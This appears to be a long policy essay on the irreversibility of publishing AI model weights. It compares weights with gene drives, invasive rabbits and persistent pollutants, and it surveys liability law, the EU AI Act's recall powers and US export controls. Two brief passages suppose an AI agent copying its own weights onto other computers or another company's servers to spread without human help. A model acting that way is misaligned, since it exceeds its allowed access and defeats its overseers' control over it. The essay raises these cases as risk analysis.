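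The escape did far less harm than it might have. CSIRO had tested the virus on other animals, it appeared to infect only rabbits, and most farmers were delighted. Rabbit numbers fell by about 60% nationally and by 85% or 90% in dry areas, where plants began to grow back. A scientist quoted by CSIRO said the results were as good as anyone could have expected, but also that the escape had cut short the debate about whether to release the virus. Australia was lucky that the virus was not more harmful, because the same flies would have carried a worse one just as far.

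### Removing rabbits from an island

Australia still has rabbits, which began to develop resistance to the calicivirus too. A female can produce five or more young several times a year, so a few survivors can quickly rebuild a population.

People have removed rabbits from smaller places. Sealers took rabbits to Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, in the 1870s. By the 2000s the rabbits had stripped whole hillsides, and rats and mice were eating seabird chicks and eggs. The Australian and Tasmanian governments paid about A$25 million to remove all three species. In 2011 staff released the calicivirus to reduce rabbit numbers, then dropped poisoned bait from helicopters over the whole island. Hunters with trained dogs then spent years looking for survivors. In 2014 the governments declared the island free of all three species.

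The virus that escaped from one island helped clear rabbits from another. It also saved some seabirds by leaving fewer poisoned rabbits for them to eat.

Macquarie Island covers about 128 square kilometres, so the project cost almost A$200,000 per square kilometre. At that price, clearing all of Australia would cost about A$1.5 trillion, and helicopters can't drop poison over farms and towns. The ocean also kept new rabbits from reaching the island while the hunters found the last ones there.

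Smallpox shows that people can sometimes reverse something that spreads by itself worldwide. The World Health Organization's intensive campaign began in 1967 and cost about $300 million. The last natural case was in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus infected only humans, and its rash made cases easy to find, so health workers could vaccinate everyone around a case before the infection moved on.

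But the information needed to make smallpox still exists. Two laboratories hold frozen stocks, and scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2018, researchers in Canada reported that they had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from ordered DNA for about $100,000. Eradicating an organism doesn't remove the instructions for rebuilding it. Model weights consist of instructions from the start, so their spread has no end point comparable to the last case of smallpox.

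### PCBs and CFCs: ending production is not removal

PCBs, or polychlorinated biphenyls, are oily liquids that hardly burn or break down, so manufacturers used them, mainly in electrical transformers and capacitors. The same stability makes them last in the environment. They collect in fat, become more concentrated at each step of the food chain, and can cause cancer and damage the immune system.

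Factories made more than a million tonnes of PCBs from 1929 onwards. The United States ended production in 1979. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004, gives its members until 2025 to stop using equipment that contains PCBs and until 2028 to deal safely with the waste. In 2016 the UN Environment Programme estimated that about 14 million tonnes of contaminated oil and equipment still needed disposal.

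If nobody adds to a stock of pollutant and it breaks down at a steady rate, the amount left after t years is:

S(t) = S0·2^(−t/T)

S0 is the amount at the start and T is the half-life, the time it takes for half to disappear. The more persistent PCBs have a half-life of roughly 10 to 15 years in the human body. With a half-life of 15 years, a quarter is left after 30 years, a tenth after 50 and a hundredth after 100. The half-life also depends on where the PCBs are. It is much shorter in air and can be several decades in buried mud.

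Companies can remove some PCBs from the environment at great expense. General Electric discharged PCBs into the Hudson River in New York until 1977. Between 2009 and 2015 it dredged about 2.75 million cubic yards of mud, at a cost of around $1.7 billion, and removed about 140 tonnes of PCBs. The river still contains some, and New York still advises people to limit how much fish they eat from it. But high-temperature incineration destroys PCBs permanently, and the PCBs that remain elsewhere cannot multiply to replace them.

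Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. The protocol required developed countries to end nearly all CFC production and use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

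Scientists usually give a gas's lifetime, which is the time the gas takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount. The lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Multiplying these lifetimes by 0.69 gives half-lives of about 36 and 71 years.

A stock declines more slowly than the formula predicts if something is still adding to it. CFC-11 has a half-life of 36 years, so the amount in the air should have fallen by 39% between its peak, around 1994, and 2020. It fell by about a sixth, mainly because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking gas made decades earlier.

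Illegal production added more CFC-11. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

The Montreal Protocol has worked, but slowly. In 2022 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after governments signed the treaty.

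### How model weights compare

The table compares these cases on whether they spread unaided, whether they decay, and whether people can find and remove them.

| Release | Spreads unaided? | Decays? | Can people detect it? | Can people remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drive | Yes, through breeding | Only if resistance or its own cost wears it down | Yes, by testing trapped animals | No proven method outdoors |
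| Rabbits in Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Only from islands and fenced areas |
| Rabbit calicivirus | Yes | Its effect weakens as rabbits become resistant | Yes, from dead rabbits and genetic tests | No |
| PCBs | Wind, water and animals move them, but they don't multiply | Yes, over years to decades | Yes, by chemical tests | Partly, at great cost |
| CFCs | The air spreads them, but they don't multiply | Yes, over decades to centuries | Yes, by sampling the air | From old equipment, but not from the air |
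| Model weights | No, people have to copy them | No, though newer models make them less useful | Public copies, but not private ones | Some public copies, but not private ones |

Model weights are easier to contain than gene drives, viruses or persistent pollutants in one respect, because they spread only when someone copies them and do nothing until someone runs them. They are harder to contain in two others, because they don't wear out and nobody can find the private copies by sampling. A biologist can estimate how common a gene drive is in a region by trapping a few hundred mosquitoes, because the animals mix, but no comparable sample exists for the files on people's disks.

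Because people have to copy and run model weights, governments and companies have points of control that they don't have with a gene-drive mosquito. Download sites can refuse to host the weights, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Courts can punish people who use a model for fraud, which may deter others. These controls matter most for very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per weight it takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people who want to use it will have to go through a company with suitable machines, and that company can keep records and turn customers away.

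The same controls do little about a small model. The compressed version of VibeVoice runs on a single gaming graphics card, so a person who clones voices with it doesn't need a cloud company. Unlike rabbits, people also hide what they are doing when they expect someone to stop them.

Published weights now need people to spread them, but that might change. Computer worms already copy themselves from machine to machine, and an AI agent that was good enough at hacking could copy its own weights in the same way if it found computers large enough to run them. The weights would then spread without human help, as the rabbit calicivirus can.

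### Where the comparisons mislead

Writers on AI tend to borrow the language of biology and pollution without working through the comparison. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing advanced open-weight models, warns of their "proliferation" and says that "once released, they cannot be contained". Kevin Esvelt, who helped to develop CRISPR gene drives and co-wrote the 2018 modelling with Noble, has since studied whether public model weights could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. Courtier-Orgogozo compares gene drives with nuclear physics, geoengineering and research on pandemic viruses, but doesn't mention AI.

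Released weights "cannot be contained" in the sense that a developer can't get every copy back. But the phrase is misleading if it suggests that weights spread like an infection whatever anyone does. Someone who believes that may stop seeking help from the websites and cloud companies that could still make a dangerous model harder to use.

Comparing weights with pollution has a different fault, which is that the number of copies is a poor measure of harm. PCBs harm whales without anyone deciding that they should, so less PCB in the sea is always better. But a copy of a model on a hospital's computer may only summarise patients' notes, and deleting it would make the hospital worse off without making anyone safer. The comparison fits better where a fault in the weights causes harm in ordinary use, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

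The success of the CFC treaty could also raise false hopes for AI, because a similar treaty on training would limit which models exist in future but leave the existing ones as they are. A limited number of companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes, so governments could cut off almost the whole supply at the factory. A limited number of companies also train leading AI models, and governments could in principle regulate them in a similar way. But this would not cut off the supply of models already released, because anyone who has the weights can copy them without going back to the company.

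Gene drives are the most instructive case for deciding when to release. Noble and colleagues doubted that a small field trial of a self-spreading drive could stay small, so researchers have to learn what they can from cages and computer models before they let anything out. An AI developer has the much better option of offering a model to the public on its own servers, watching for months how people use and misuse it, and switching it off if necessary, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

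## Nuclear accidents and the EU liability directive: harm too large to compensate

A recall prevents future injuries but does nothing for people the product has already hurt. They can sue the maker under tort law, which lets victims of wrongful harm seek compensation. The prospect of being sued gives makers a reason to take care. It also gives carmakers a reason to run recalls properly, because every unrepaired car could lead to another claim.

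Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, it can't limit its future liability by recalling them. Liability therefore has to influence the developer before release, when it decides whether to publish and how much to spend on safety. This works only if the developer expects to pay for the harm. Victims must be able to prove who caused their loss, the developer must have enough money to compensate them, and money must be able to make up for the loss.

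### Defendants who can't pay

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay a court award "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how such people and firms behave before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose that an AI company has assets of $10 billion, and that releasing its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

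| | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Value of halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |

Suppose the expected harm from releasing a model is $1 billion, of which the company expects to pay $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but the company would lose money by buying it because its expected liability would fall by only $5 million. The company might also release a model that it should have withheld. If it expected to earn $100 million from the release, that would be far more than its expected liability but only a tenth of the expected harm.

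In Shavell's model, spending x on care leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·L. A company that cares only about its average profit and has assets A smaller than L will roughly minimise x + p(x)·A instead. Here A is a hundredth of L, so the company will buy a safeguard only if it prevents at least $100 of expected harm for every dollar it costs.

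Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays nothing if it took reasonable care. If a court regarded the safeguard in the example as reasonable care, buying it would save the company the full $10 million of expected liability instead of $5 million. Both sums are far below $500 million, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a leading AI model.

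### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the company to insure itself for the full amount, which the company has little reason to do voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. With compulsory insurance, the AI company would pay a premium of about $1 billion and would release the model only if the release was worth at least that much to it.

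Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge less for a safer model. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because the company no longer risks its own assets.

Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares with compulsory insurance. But an asset requirement may exclude firms that ought to operate. In his 1986 paper, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Its owner might gladly pay the $100,000 but lack the $2 million in assets that a regulator demanded. An asset requirement for AI would similarly favour the largest companies over universities and small developers, however good their safety work was.

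No insurer would cover $1 trillion. The law professor Gabriel Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Insurers also prefer independent losses, such as house fires in different towns, but one flaw in a widely copied model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* (2014) lists correlated risks and catastrophic losses among the factors that affect how well liability works as insurance.

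### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when people generally thought that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit liability and guarantee victims some money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law works now.

The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that is commercially available. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) sets the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is:

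95 × $158.026 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the shared part can raise this to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether to pay for any further damage, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Price-Anderson deals fairly well with the risk that an owner can't pay. Owners must show every year that they could pay their share, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or their accounts. If one defaults, the regulator can pay on its behalf and claim its property. Victims' claims are also easier to win after a severe release of radiation, because owners must waive most legal defences. But owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident could wait until the seventh year for the last of the pooled money.

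The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims from a US accident have never exceeded the first layer of insurance.

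The damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan would have exceeded the US limit on nuclear liability. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put damage to the public above $90 billion. The combined limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it spares nuclear companies part of the cost of the worst accidents and so makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, probably sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit.

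The critics are right that the cap weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents. If the owner of a single reactor caused $16.3 billion of damage, it would pay about $166 million into the pool, the same amount that owners would pay for every other reactor. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but the size of that loss doesn't depend on the harm done to the neighbours. However, a company worth $10 billion could not pay $90 billion even if the cap were abolished. The pool probably gives victims more than they could collect from most single owners, and it gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of the others.

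A government could set up a similar pool for AI by requiring developers to join before they publish weights. Far fewer companies train leading models than own nuclear reactors, so each would have to contribute more. Ten developers would need to promise $1.63 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion, and the pool would still cover less than 2% of the damage from the trillion-dollar accident in the earlier example.

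The nuclear pool also depends on a regulator that knows where every reactor is and can take away an owner's licence. A regulator could list the original developers of AI models, but the people who later copy and alter those models would be much harder to bring into the pool.

### The EU directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from December 9. Products already on the market, including every model discussed so far, stay under a 1985 directive that left it uncertain whether software counts as a product.

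Member states have to write the new rules into national law by December 9. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

Software is a product under the new directive, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information and "mere source code" are not products. The directive doesn't mention model weights. A court would probably treat them as software, or as a component of an AI system, because a computer runs them to produce the system's behaviour. But a developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information.

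A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts it. This should help victims who would otherwise have to explain how a neural network works.

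Under the European Union directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss of private data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy by themselves. A pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money to a criminal would therefore have no claim under it for the money, and neither would a company whose files an AI-assisted attack had destroyed. Both might have claims under other national laws.

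Under the directive, member states can't cap a manufacturer's liability as Price-Anderson does. But the directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so in practice their assets limit what victims can recover. If the manufacturer is insolvent or nobody is liable, a member state may compensate victims from a special fund, preferably one not financed with public money. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but a copy of a model will still work after that.

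### Liability and control after release

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model has to keep it safe.

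The position of a developer that publishes weights is less clear. It can offer a corrected version, but the directive's preamble relieves manufacturers of responsibility for missing updates when they cannot control installation, such as when an owner ignores an update. A developer that gives up control may therefore have fewer continuing duties than one that keeps it, which is an awkward incentive. A developer that publishes weights still remains liable for defects present at release.

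Most countries also excuse a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A developer controls a hosted model until it shuts the model down, but arguably loses control of published weights on the day of release. It could therefore avoid liability for a danger in those weights that researchers discovered a month later.

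### A harmful derivative under EU law

Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to recommend dangerous doses of medicine. A hobbyist removes the refusals by fine-tuning and shares the altered model for free. A second company builds it into a paid health app, and a customer who follows the app's advice becomes seriously ill.

The customer's best claim is against the app company, which sold a defective product. The company can't avoid liability by blaming whoever made the faulty part. The hobbyist probably owes nothing, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Without this exemption, volunteers could face unlimited claims over software they gave away, which would strongly discourage sharing.

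If the hobbyist had sold the altered model, the rules on substantial modification would apply. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the new version, although they aren't liable for defects in parts they didn't change. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it makes the product more hazardous, or hazardous in a new way, and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. Removing refusals increases the hazard. But developers know that users do this, so a thorough risk assessment would have covered it, and the seller could argue that the modification wasn't substantial.

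The original developer can't avoid liability just because the model was free, since the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services would probably be covered. It would argue that the model's refusals worked on the day of release and that the defect came later. The customer could reply that safeguards anyone can easily remove were defective from the start. The customer could also argue that a licence to modify the model amounts to consent, which would bring the hobbyist's changes within the developer's control. Courts have not decided either point.

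The outcome is worse for victims if a criminal uses the hobbyist's version to attack a hospital and patients die. There is no app company to sue, and the criminal is probably anonymous or poor. Under the EU rules, a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. But the families would have to find out which model the criminal used and trace it to its developer, which is often difficult, and then persuade a court that the original model was defective.

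### Weil's proposal: charging for catastrophes in advance

Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent an accident whose damages would far exceed what it could pay, even if it is certain to lose in court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He proposes that when a smaller accident happens, courts charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss.

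In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined an accident that could have gone much worse. The system had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people, which is 100 expected deaths, and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity, which is about 8,000 more. His interviewer mentioned that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which would put the expected harm at $81 billion, though Weil noted that courts tend to use lower figures.

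The charge is H/q, where H is the expected harm from the catastrophe and q is the chance of a smaller accident, so the developer pays H on average. The company in the earlier example created an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose its model also had a 20% chance of causing an accident that the company could pay for. The court would add $1 billion ÷ 0.2 = $5 billion to the victims' compensation. If the company halved the risk of catastrophe, the charge would fall to $2.5 billion and the company's expected bill would fall by $500 million, which is what the improvement is worth to society.

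If the smaller accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the charge would have to be $20 billion, but the company has only $10 billion. The scheme then has the same judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve. It also collects nothing if the catastrophe happens before any smaller accident. Weil would therefore combine it with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026) he proposed that the required insurance should increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

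Strict liability already applies to some unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If one company trained a model, another fine-tuned it and a third deployed it, Weil would let victims sue all three. Each would be strictly liable if its own step was abnormally dangerous. In most US states, a victim could then collect full damages from any one of them.

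This would make it much harder for the developer of an open-weight model to blame a later modification. It could also discourage releases that do more good than harm, because the developer would pay for the damage done with its model but would earn nothing from a hospital or a language community that used it for free.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

Current US law wouldn't allow most of this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable. In the example above, if the victims lost $100 million, the charge would be 50 times their loss. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but it couldn't simply override the constitutional limit.

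Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, while experts disagree wildly about how likely it was. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that a jury would consider how risky the people who released this system should have thought it was, not the chance of AI ever causing human extinction. The way the system failed would be evidence. He adds that individual juries can be wrong as long as their errors roughly cancel out, because developers respond to the average. Random errors would cancel out, but juries could easily share a bias. Most of them might overestimate the danger after a frightening accident and overlook it after a dull one.

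Companies could also learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger the charge without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the charge depend heavily on whether the best ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A company would face little or no extra charge if its chatbot insulted a customer, but might face a very large one if its AI agent copied itself to another company's servers. This correction is sensible, but it requires juries to estimate another quantity.

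Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate leading AI directly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He told AXRP that neither governments nor developers yet know which steps would make a system safe, and that liability leaves it to the developers, who have most of the expertise, to find out. He doesn't oppose safety rules, as long as following them doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

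Weil's case for liability is strongest where regulators know less than the companies do. It is weaker for published weights, because a small developer with no money may ignore the threat of a lawsuit, while a regulator can still stop the release beforehand.

### Large harm, irreversible harm and harm with no survivors

A harm can be too large for one company to pay for and still be repairable. If a computer failure stops factories for a week, the factories reopen afterward, and enough money could cover the losses. A bigger insurance pool or a government fund helps with this kind of harm, and Price-Anderson was designed for it.

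An irreversible harm may be small enough that any company could afford the compensation. Courts award damages for individual deaths every day, but the money only supports the family. Someone whose face appears in fake sexual images may receive a payment and still find the images online years later. More money would not undo either harm, so preventing such harms is worth more than the size of the award suggests.

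Publishing weights is also irreversible, but it isn't harmful in itself, and most published models will probably never cause a serious accident. If one does, the developer can compensate the first victims in full but still be unable to stop the same model from harming others. The developer may run out of money while copies are still in use.

Human extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate, and a disaster that destroyed the courts would have much the same effect. Compensation is useless for such harms, however rich the developer is. Only measures that take effect before the disaster can help, such as Weil's charge on smaller accidents or a rule that prevents the release.

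## The EU AI Act and US export controls: legal orders against a model already public

Unlike a court awarding damages, a regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model before it has hurt anyone. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the recall of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and fine a company that refuses. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to shut down Claude Fable 5. Both powers apply to the company that made the model, but most people who hold published weights have never dealt with that company.

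### Article 93 of the AI Act

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a model's provider to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It may ask for safety measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. It may also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

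The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluates them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before requesting safety measures, but it can request a recall without an evaluation if the recall is "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably go to court if the Commission requested a recall without test results to justify it.

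The AI Office can open talks with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of new models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change Article 93. The Commission does not appear to have used the article in the first four months of its enforcement powers.

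### What a willing provider could do

Suppose the Commission concludes that a published model gives usable help with attacks on power grids, and the developer agrees to do everything it can. The developer could carry out a real withdrawal by deleting the weights from its own pages, switching off its hosted version, publishing a safer model, asking other sites to remove their copies, and writing to the businesses it knows are using the old one.

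The developer could not get back copies that people had already downloaded. But the Act defines a recall by its aim, so a notice asking everyone to delete the model might satisfy the law, however few people complied.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. The Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA for less than $600 would have been far below that threshold. Most modified models therefore have no provider of their own to receive a request.

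A provider outside Europe could refuse to comply. The threat of a fine puts some pressure on a company that sells hosted models to European customers, but very little on one that only gives weights away.

### Why US export controls exempt published weights

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, extended them to model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence for every destination, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's ability.

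The rule exempted any model whose weights someone had "published". *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that technology counts as published under export law once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The result looks perverse, because a company needed a licence to send secret weights to its own data centre abroad but not to release the same weights to the whole world.

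The exemption had a practical reason, since a licensing officer considers who will receive an item and where it will go, and a public download has no particular recipient or destination. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* likewise attributes the gap to the difficulty of containing weights after publication. BIS is not enforcing the control on closed weights either. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

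The government has more power before publication. As the Harvard Law Review blog explains, the June order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, in which the department told one company directly that it needed a licence. The department could presumably send a similar letter to a US developer about to publish weights, but a letter sent the day after publication would achieve much less.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers.

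Advanced chips are the clearest example, because they are physical objects that few companies make. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to them. Data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around its limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries.

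The chip rule doesn't retrieve any weights. It may delay the next Chinese model, and it makes it harder for Chinese companies to run a very large existing model abroad. It doesn't affect a fraudster in Europe who runs a small model on a gaming computer. Similarly, according to an article in Just Security, export controls in general may provide time but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread through open-weight releases.

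### Download sites, clouds and app stores

Most people look for models on sites such as Hugging Face or GitHub, which could obey an order to remove a model within minutes. The site could also block new uploads of the same file by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a compressed or fine-tuned copy would get through unless the site used a more sophisticated test. The order would also leave copies available through torrents, on private disks and on sites in other countries.

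European authorities could approach a download site without using Article 93. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets national authorities order a host to act against illegal content. It is unclear whether illegal content would include the weights of a model that the Commission had asked its provider to recall.

Cloud companies differ in how much they know about the models running on their machines. A business such as Featherless, which offers customers a menu of models, knows which ones it runs and could remove one immediately. A company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know what its customers load onto them, and many customers would leave if it started searching their files. It does know who is paying and how many chips they use, which is useful for spotting a model as large as Kimi K3 but not a small voice cloner.

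US officials have tried to make more use of what cloud companies know about their customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but the proposal never took effect. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the January 2025 rule on weights, listed a request to help train a controlled model for certain foreign companies as a warning sign for cloud companies. Both measures concerned training, but somebody who wants to misuse a finished model needs far less computing power and is harder to pick out among ordinary customers.

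A US order also has little effect on clouds in China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give weights away and then sell the services around them. If so, the more that strategy succeeds, the fewer users Washington can reach through American clouds.

App stores can limit access to tools that need no technical skill. If Apple and Google remove an app that undresses people in photographs, many potential users won't look for it elsewhere. But the same service may have a website, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. The stores also review the app, not the model behind it, which normally runs on a server, so the app's maker can switch models without changing anything a reviewer would see.

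### Businesses and individual users

Businesses that build a model into their products are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law, so an order to stop using the model would work well against a fault that harms them or their customers. It would do almost nothing about deliberate misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection to proposals to stop US companies from using Chinese models, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

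Criminal law can reach individuals. The UK government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a private copy on a laptop, which an order to a developer or website would not affect. Police still have to find the copy, often after seizing the computer for some other reason. But anyone who has the tool now has a strong reason to delete it and an even stronger one not to share it, which matters because sharing keeps a withdrawn model in circulation.

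A ban on possession is easiest to justify when a tool has little or no legitimate use. The UK offence covers tools made for abuse, not every general image model that someone could use for it. Banning possession of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it is good at hacking would criminalise programmers who use it to fix their own code. Even the narrow UK offence makes work difficult for safety testers, and the government has proposed allowing approved organisations to check whether models can produce abuse images.

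The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied since December 2, 2026. The ban, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Regulators can use it to shut down commercial services whichever model they use, without tracing a derivative back to its origin. But the Act puts no duties on a teenager who runs an image model at home. That is a matter for national criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such fakes a crime.

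Laws on use also leave people free to use models for harmless things, as most want to. But punishment comes after the harm, if at all. The threat of it may deter a student from making a fake nude of a classmate, but it does little to deter a group planning to start a pandemic.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made these issues a political argument in Washington in July 2026. In 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Yet that same year the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred US companies from their models without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)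 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since threatened Chinese developers of open-weight models with sanctions. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, described in Just Security, went further and would have banned imports of all Chinese models and exports of American ones to China.

Supporters of restrictions had commercial as well as military reasons. A commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued that the Chinese military's use of these models threatened Americans, and that the models' popularity with US companies was displacing American open-source developers.

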